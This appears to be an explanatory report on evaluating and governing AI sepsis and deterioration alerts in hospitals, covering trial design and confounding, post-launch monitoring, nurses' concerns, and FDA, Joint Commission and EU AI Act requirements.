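*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 patients with sepsis after the model's launch with 5,065 before it. After the launch, mortality was 9.5%, compared with a statistical forecast of 11.4% without the alerts. That difference would mean 22 lives saved in five months. The full sepsis bundle was given to 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%.

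However, actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The improvement was clear at only one of the two hospitals. The share of patients who received timely antibiotics was just 1.8 percentage points above the forecast, a difference of about 20 patients. It's unlikely that 20 more timely prescriptions saved 22 lives, although fluids and other care also improved.

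Combining many studies doesn't remove errors of this kind. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies with 19,580 patients, in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death (margin of error 9% to 29%). *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) included only randomized trials published by mid-2024, before SCREEN, and found seven, with 3,409 patients. The odds of death were 16% lower, but the margin of error ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. The larger analysis has a narrower margin of error because it has more patients, but that margin doesn't account for any bias its studies share.

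### What the TREWS study compared

People often cite TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins, as proof that AI sepsis alerts save lives. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and prompted clinicians to evaluate its alerts and confirm those that looked like sepsis. The main analysis, published in 2022, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they started antibiotics.

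*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had lower mortality than those whose alert was confirmed later or not at all. After adjustment, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

This comparison can't show whether having TREWS is better than not having it, because every patient had an alert. It compares fast and slow responses to those alerts, and response speed wasn't randomly assigned. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that slow confirmation may mean the care team was small or overwhelmed, which could harm patients with or without an alert.

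Suppose, for example, that an alert has no effect at all. On well-staffed shifts 14% of patients with sepsis die, and on busy shifts 18% do. Clinicians confirm 80% of alerts promptly on the well-staffed shifts and 40% on the busy ones:

| | Prompt confirmation | Late or no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on well-staffed shifts | 400 | 100 |
| Patients on busy shifts | 200 | 300 |
| Expected deaths | 92 | 68 |
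| Mortality | 15.3% | 17.0% |

Patients with prompt confirmation have a 10% lower mortality even though the alert did nothing for them.

Patients whose sepsis is confirmed quickly may also differ from those whose sepsis is confirmed later. A clinician quickly confirms sepsis in someone with a fever, a cough and a clear chest infection. A patient with cancer, heart failure and vague confusion takes longer to diagnose and may be more likely to die whatever the treatment. But the sickest patients may instead get the fastest attention, which would make prompt confirmation look less useful than it is. The researchers adjusted for many differences, but only for those in the records.

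*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study published in January 2026, has the same weakness. It covers 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert. Of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the others, but that is only about 15 arrests versus 31.

Researchers could make a better comparison for either system by hiding a random share of its alerts. They would then compare all patients whose alerts were shown, including those whose alerts staff ignored, with all patients whose alerts were hidden.

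### Why faster treatment may not save lives

In the randomized trials, alerts had a clearer effect on what staff did than on how many patients died. Several factors could keep faster treatment from lowering mortality.

**Staff had already recognized the patient.** In a Thai trial that the review of AI in internal medicine describes, 60.1% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour without alerts, compared with 68.4% with alerts. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In SCREEN, 72% of patients whose alerts were hidden from staff still received new antibiotics during their ward stay.

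**The alert came too late.** Low blood pressure and fast breathing often appear after sepsis has already damaged organs. Nurses in SCREEN recorded vital signs every four hours and alertness every 12 hours, which delayed the alert further.

**Some patients may not have had sepsis.** In the trial by Leisman and colleagues, clinicians had judged sepsis likely in every patient, but about 69% had no positive culture, and staff stopped antibiotics within 48 hours for about a third. Negative cultures don't rule out an infection, but many of these patients probably had little to gain from the bundle.

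*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023.

**The trial was too small.** The reminders in Leisman's trial raised the share of patients who received the full bundle by 5.6 percentage points. Even if the bundle halved a patient's risk of dying, which is a generous assumption, overall mortality would fall only from 8.3% to about 8.1%. A trial would need more than 200,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. SCREEN aimed for 65,250 patients in total and could detect only a larger fall, from 3.13% to 2.46%.

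A trial that finds no difference in deaths may provide little evidence about whether the alerts work. If it also finds no difference in how staff treated patients, the alerts probably failed before they could affect survival, and a larger trial of the same system would be a waste.

### Randomized trials of deterioration alerts

CONCERN, an early warning system from Columbia University and its partners, has had the most encouraging result so far in a randomized trial of a general deterioration alert. It uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping, because a nurse who is worried about a patient takes more readings and writes more notes than the rules require, often before the vital signs change much. The system shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name and updates it every hour. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and the hospitals didn't require any particular response.

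Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to show the CONCERN icon or not. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, mortality was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given moment was 36% lower with the icon (margin of error 22% to 47%). Hospital stays were about 9% shorter, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent.

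More transfers and fewer deaths fit the idea that doctors noticed problems sooner. But several features of the trial make the size of the benefit uncertain:

- **Different units:** The group without the icon had 12 intensive care units and the group with it had nine. Patients in intensive care are more likely to die, so the raw figures, including the one death per 250 patients, probably exaggerate the benefit. The adjusted result takes intensive care into account.
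- **First events only:** The analysis stopped at a patient's first bad event. A patient who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer and not as a death. An alert that only moved dying patients sooner would appear to prevent deaths. The additional transfers are too few to explain the whole difference unless nearly all of those patients died.
- **Excluded patients:** The researchers left out patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any bad event. If the icon prompted more conversations about such orders, some dying patients would have dropped out of the group with the icon.
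- **Patients who moved:** Patients often changed units, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient whom the icon helped on Monday could count toward the other group by Wednesday.

A second trial could settle much of this by counting every death in the hospital, whatever came before it, and analyzing patients by the first unit they entered, which is how SCREEN assigned patients to groups.

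Earlier trials found less benefit. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013) reported that patients who triggered an alert were about nine times as likely to die as the others, so the system clearly identified patients at high risk. But notifying a nurse did not change rates of death or transfer to intensive care. The randomized trial from 2014 that sent alerts to a rapid response team also found no reduction in either.

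Warnings to physicians have done better in at least one case. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomized trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which an AI read each patient's electrocardiogram and warned the physician if the risk of death was high. The trial met its main goal of reducing deaths. Each alert followed a single test, so the result is weak evidence about the burden of continuous monitoring.

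### What to record besides deaths

A trial should also measure each step between the alert and the patient, and use what researchers call "balancing measures" to track any harm the alerts cause.

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Response time | Time from delivery to a bedside assessment, including the slowest tenth |
| Alerts per clinician | Alerts per shift for each role, including repeats |
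| Unnecessary antibiotics | Courses that staff stop within 48 hours, and new *C. difficile* infections |
| Care drawn away | Late vital signs, late treatment and deaths among patients without alerts |

Even a good result is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly staff responded to the alerts. In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 study of Korean hospitals, patients moved to stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner after an AI system went live, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure whether staff had acknowledged the alerts, so they couldn't tell whether the system was responsible.

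The number of alerts varies greatly between systems that report similar benefits. COMPOSER sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Patients who triggered an alert in SCREEN had a median of three. A hospital can't assume that a benefit found when nurses get a few alerts a month will still appear when they get several per shift.

A study that includes only patients with sepsis can easily miss unnecessary treatment. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need. A trial should therefore count antibiotics and their side effects in everyone on the unit.

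The effect on patients without alerts is the hardest to measure. SCREEN's main result covers every eligible patient on the wards, so any harm to patients without alerts would have reduced the measured benefit. Researchers can measure that harm separately by comparing patients who never triggered an alert on wards where staff see alerts with those on wards where alerts are hidden. Escobar made a similar check for Kaiser's system, though not in a randomized trial, and found no sign of harm. Delays in taking vital signs are a useful early measure because they show that patients are getting less attention long before there are enough deaths to compare.

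Kshatri adds inequity to the list. In the English results, older patients seemed to benefit more at two trusts, so a trial should report its outcomes by age and for other groups of patients.

### Trials under way

A trial at eight hospitals of the University of Maryland Medical System began in February 2026 and aims to include 150,000 patients. It tests two scores that rate a patient's risk over the next four hours from 1 to 4. SEPSys predicts sepsis, and RESCUE predicts cardiac arrest, death, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team.

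Units receive the scores in steps, and at any time a unit may have neither score, one or both. This lets the researchers estimate what each score adds, and whether the second still helps when staff already have the first. Most evaluations don't test this, although many hospitals run several alert systems at once.

The main outcome is how soon staff measure vital signs after a score rises from 1 or 2 to 3 or 4. Syfrah (2025), a site that tracks clinical trials, lists December 2027 as the expected end of data collection for this outcome and December 2028 for the others. The first result will therefore show whether the scores draw staff's attention to patients, but faster checks don't guarantee better treatment.

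Deterioration is a secondary outcome. If it includes calls to the rapid response team, as the RESCUE score does, it will have the same problem as Stanford's measure. The researchers could avoid this problem by reporting deaths and cardiac arrests separately.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the published plan for a stepped-wedge trial of an AI cardiac arrest alert at several hospitals in South Korea. Wards will start using the alert in random order, so the result, unlike that of the earlier Korean comparison, won't depend on which patients staff chose to respond to.

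## Keeping watch after the system goes live, and meeting the rules

A hospital keeps changing after a trial ends. A ward may start taking sicker patients, the laboratory may change how it reports a test, or a software update may move a field that the model reads. Any of these changes can make alerts less accurate without producing an error message. The hospital can catch many such problems early if someone checks the same few figures every month.

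### A monthly review

| Measure | What a bad trend suggests | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per patient-day | A rise suggests sicker patients or a faulty input. A sudden fall suggests missing data or alerts that someone switched off | The data feed or sensor, before the threshold |
| Alerts per clinician per shift | If alerts per patient-day are steady, the unit has fewer staff or one role receives too many alerts | Staffing or the list of recipients |
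| Positive predictive value per alert | More repeats, a new kind of false alert, or treatment that prevents the predicted events | The filter or snooze for the most common false alert |
| Median response time | A heavier workload or less trust in the alerts | The number of alerts per clinician |
| Slowest tenth of response times | If the median is steady, a gap at certain hours or on one unit | The backup for those hours |
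| Unanswered alerts | Failed delivery, wrong recipients or staff who have given up on the alert | Delivery, then what the alert tells staff |
| Deteriorations without an alert | Old or missing measurements, too high a threshold or a worse model | How often staff measure those patients |
| Differences between units or patient groups | Less frequent measurements, or a model that underestimates some patients' risk | Measurements, then the threshold for that unit |

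Lowering the threshold before checking for faults is quick, but if a laboratory feed has failed, this restores the number of alerts by flagging patients on less information and does not fix the feed.

A fall in alerts can also mean staff have silenced them. In an interview for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, a nurse in China described colleagues who turned off blood pressure monitoring so the machine would not alarm, however low the pressure fell.

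One ward produces too few events to judge a model every month. At its higher threshold, the example ward gets about 129 alerts a month, of which nine are true, so the positive predictive value is 7%. By chance alone, the number of true alerts would vary between about 4 and 15, and the positive predictive value between 3% and 12%. Ten such wards would have 90 true alerts among 1,290, and the value would vary by chance only between about 5.5% and 8.5%. Response times and unanswered alerts are useful even on one ward, because every alert provides data on them.

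Comparisons between patient groups need more time. Suppose the model catches 50% of deteriorations in one group and 40% in another. The hospital would need about 390 deteriorations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The ten wards would take a little over four months to reach this number if the groups were the same size, and much longer if one group were small.

### When a working model looks worse

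Prompt treatment can make a correct alert count as false, as it does in testing, so a model's measured accuracy can fall after the launch because its alerts are working. Suppose the ten wards ran the model silently for a month and then showed its alerts to staff. The table compares that silent month with two possible later months, one in which staff prevent a third of the deteriorations that the model flags, and one in which the model itself has become worse:

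| | Silent running | Staff prevent a third | Model is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations | 180 | 150 | 180 |
| With an alert | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Without an alert | 90 | 90 | 120 |
| All alerts | 1,290 | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 40% | 33% |

The positive predictive value is the same in both later months, and sensitivity falls in both. The months differ only in the number of deteriorations without an alert. That number stays at 90 with good treatment after alerts, because nobody received an alert about those patients, but rises to 120 with a worse model. The hospital should therefore track missed deteriorations per 1,000 patient-days (10 in the first case and 13 in the second) alongside sensitivity.

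Sicker patients would also raise that rate, so the hospital needs other checks. It can follow patients whose scores peak just below the threshold. These patients trigger no alert, so if the model still works, they should deteriorate about as often as before, unless staff can see their scores and act on them. Clinicians can also repeat the blind review from silent running on a sample of the alerts that counted as false. If they judge that the same share of those patients were getting worse as in the earlier review, the model is probably still sound. A drop in accuracy from one day to the next usually points to a data fault.

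The cleanest test is to hide a small random share of alerts and see how often those patients deteriorate. But the hospital would be withholding warnings it believes are useful, so it would need ethical approval and a rule for showing the alert anyway when the risk is very high.

Retraining a model on data from after the launch can turn an apparent decline in performance into a real one. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain breathing pattern used to deteriorate, and prompt treatment has cut this to 10%. The retrained model rates the pattern as fairly low risk and stops flagging it, so staff lose the warning that led them to treat those patients early. Developers can reduce the problem by counting urgent treatment after an alert as a deterioration event, although the model then partly learns to predict what clinicians do.

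Changes in how staff work can also make a model less accurate, even if the patients stay the same. CONCERN depends on patterns in nurses' record-keeping, and some hospitals are now installing microphones that help write those records. If nurses chart less by hand, a worried nurse may no longer leave the same pattern for the model to detect.

### Retiring an alert

Parkview, a US health system, has a formal process to list, evaluate, modify and retire its alerts, according to Joseph (2026), in *Designing for Health*. A hospital should consider retiring an alert if staff can't name an action to take in response, if they rarely respond to it even after the hospital has fixed how it is delivered, or if another alert flags the same patients.

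The last reason requires counting how often each alert is the first warning. Suppose an old sepsis alert goes off 1,200 times a year, and 40 of those alerts come before sepsis. In 37 of the 40 cases, a newer alert or a nurse had already raised the problem, so the old alert was the first warning for only three patients, or one for every 400 alerts. Keeping it makes sense only if one such warning justifies 399 wasted visits.

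The safest way to remove an alert is to reverse the silent run. The hospital hides the alert on a few units but keeps calculating it, and each time a patient deteriorates, staff check whether the hidden alert would have been the first warning. The hospital should decide in advance what result would lead it to restore the alert. A short run can be falsely reassuring, because even if the hidden alert would have been first in none of 60 cases, the true share could still be as high as 5%.

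Staff need to know in advance when the hospital will remove an alert, because some may have come to rely on it and stopped looking for the problem themselves. Protocols may depend on it too. If a sepsis alert automatically prompts a blood test, that test needs a new trigger before the hospital removes the alert.

### What nurses object to

Some of the strongest complaints about AI alerts concern things that a monthly review can miss. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse's night shift, during which she uses at least eight kinds of AI. While she is checking one patient, a remote nurse whose name she never learns sends her an alert to check another who might fall. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry critically. Wells and Park based the character on real nurses' experiences, gathered partly in focus groups, so the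 story illustrates the complaints but can't show how common they are.

**Added work.** Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, worries that developers build tools without involving nurses and that hospitals then give nurses tools that make their work harder (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). The magazine of National Nurses United, a union, also complains that nurses lose time to false alarms from "advanced alert monitoring". That phrase is nearly the name of Kaiser's system, which still takes some of a ward nurse's time even though remote nurses screen its alerts.

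Alarm fatigue can develop even when alerts are few. American Nurse describes a nurse who began to delay her responses after three false alarms in a month. This is one person's account, but it fits the evidence that nurses judge an alert by how often it has been right.

**Surveillance.** *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said AI was tracking their behavior. Goettl raises a related concern about microphones in patients' rooms, which also pick up small talk, and asks where the recordings end up.

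The monthly review adds to this problem, since it requires records of who received each alert and when they reached the patient. A hospital can report response times by unit and shift, without names, and open an individual's record only to investigate a serious event. It should agree on this with staff before the system starts. Nurses who expect to be punished for slow responses have a reason to press "accept" early, which would also make the data useless.

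**Pressure to follow the machine.** A computer system in a Nevada emergency room flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the hospital's protocol required the nurse, Adam Hart, to give a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately, according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. Under a protocol like this, a false alert leads to unnecessary treatment, and that much fluid can be dangerous for patients whose heart or kidneys can't cope with it.

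In a survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose workplaces use automated predictions said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgment. Of all the nurses surveyed, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. National Nurses United ran the survey, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer it. Nurses don't have to be able to change a score as long as they can record a disagreement and act on it.

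### How developers have replied, and what nurses have changed

Epic has responded to criticism of its sepsis model by saying that studies in clinical use found better outcomes and that its second version performs better, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The Cleveland trial and later tests of the second version partly support both claims. Neither claim addresses the complaint about workload, because a better model can still send mostly false alerts.

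Goettl also sees promise in sepsis alerts. Staff may notice a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours only at the last reading, whereas a model can combine the trend with a nurse's notes and an old infection in the patient's record. Goettl mainly objects to leaving nurses out. A hospital adding a new tool to emergency triage needs a nurse who knows how an alert moves through the record system and another who works in triage and knows what happens when an alert arrives during an assessment.

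Nurses' involvement has already changed some systems. Duke lengthened its snooze as a result of working with the nurses who receive the pages, and CONCERN uses nurses' worry as its main input. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. Neither example proves that involving nurses improves results, since nobody compared the same system with and without their help.

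### US rules for time-critical software

Software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the US definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information, such as a single test result. It must also offer recommendations without directing the clinician, and let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation.

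In the guidance it reissued on January 29, 2026, the FDA says that software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because a clinician probably won't have time for such a review. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which it says increases under time pressure. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them.

The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician, and software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. The device rules therefore still apply to an urgent alert even if the screen shows a clear explanation.

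The guidance doesn't state how many hours make a decision urgent, but one pair of examples gives a rough idea. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from a few ordinary measurements, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Most deterioration models make predictions for the next 24 hours or less.

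The FDA's earlier guidance considered urgency under the third criterion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the FDA no longer does this but still considers urgency under the fourth criterion, so the change doesn't exempt urgent alerts from device regulation. The guidance is not legally binding, and calling software a device doesn't mean that the FDA has reviewed it. A hospital should ask the vendor whether the product has clearance, and for which patients and uses.

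### What the Joint Commission requires

The Joint Commission's alarm requirements are now part of its National Performance Goals, which replaced the National Patient Safety Goals on January 1, 2026 without adding new requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025). The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) requires a hospital to identify its most important alarm signals by considering staff input, the risk if nobody responds, past incidents, published guidelines and whether each signal is needed or just adds to alarm fatigue.

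The hospital must then have written policies on suitable alarm settings, on when staff can change or disable an alarm, and on who may do so. The policies must also cover monitoring alarms, responding to them, and checking that the alarms work. A rule about who may switch off an alarm applies to the blood pressure monitors that the nurse in China described.

A separate requirement on deterioration calls for written criteria for early warning signs and for how staff should respond to them, but not for a rapid response team. The alarm requirement doesn't mention AI, so a hospital has to decide whether to manage AI alerts under it. Doing so makes sense, because alarms and AI alerts take up the same nurses' attention.

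The goals also require a committee to review resuscitation cases. The Joint Commission suggests checking how often warning signs came before cardiac arrests outside critical care. A hospital can use the same review to find deteriorations that triggered no alert.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on AI that covers governance, bias and the reporting of safety events. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is voluntary. A related certificate assesses how a hospital manages AI and does not evaluate individual products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, so it does not show that a particular alert works.

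### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A protocol that requires a nurse to treat every flagged patient would be hard to reconcile with the authority to override the system.

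These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in force by late July 2026 postponed them. The European Parliament gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component under EU product safety laws. Emergency triage software is on the Act's stand-alone list. Ward monitoring software that needs outside assessment as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

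That date could change again because the EU is also revising its medical device law. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the revision could remove medical devices from the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in keeping the rules. Even so, a hospital signing a long contract should ask the vendor to plan for both outcomes.

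### Limits that a hospital has to set itself

The FDA's guidance, the Joint Commission's goals and the AI Act set no maximum share of false alerts and no maximum response time. The alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8 ranks alarms by urgency but gives no figure for how many a nurse can handle. A single legal limit would be hard to write, since a positive predictive value of 10% may be fine for a two-minute check and unacceptable for an automatic shock.

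The hospital therefore has to set its own limits. For the ten wards, it might allow an average of six alerts per ward per day and require a bedside assessment within 30 minutes for 90% of them. It might also investigate whenever missed deteriorations in a month exceed 12 per 1,000 patient-days, which is about the highest monthly rate expected by chance if the usual rate is 10. If the hospital writes these limits into the alarm policy that the Joint Commission already requires, staff can cite them when a unit has too many alerts or too few people to respond.
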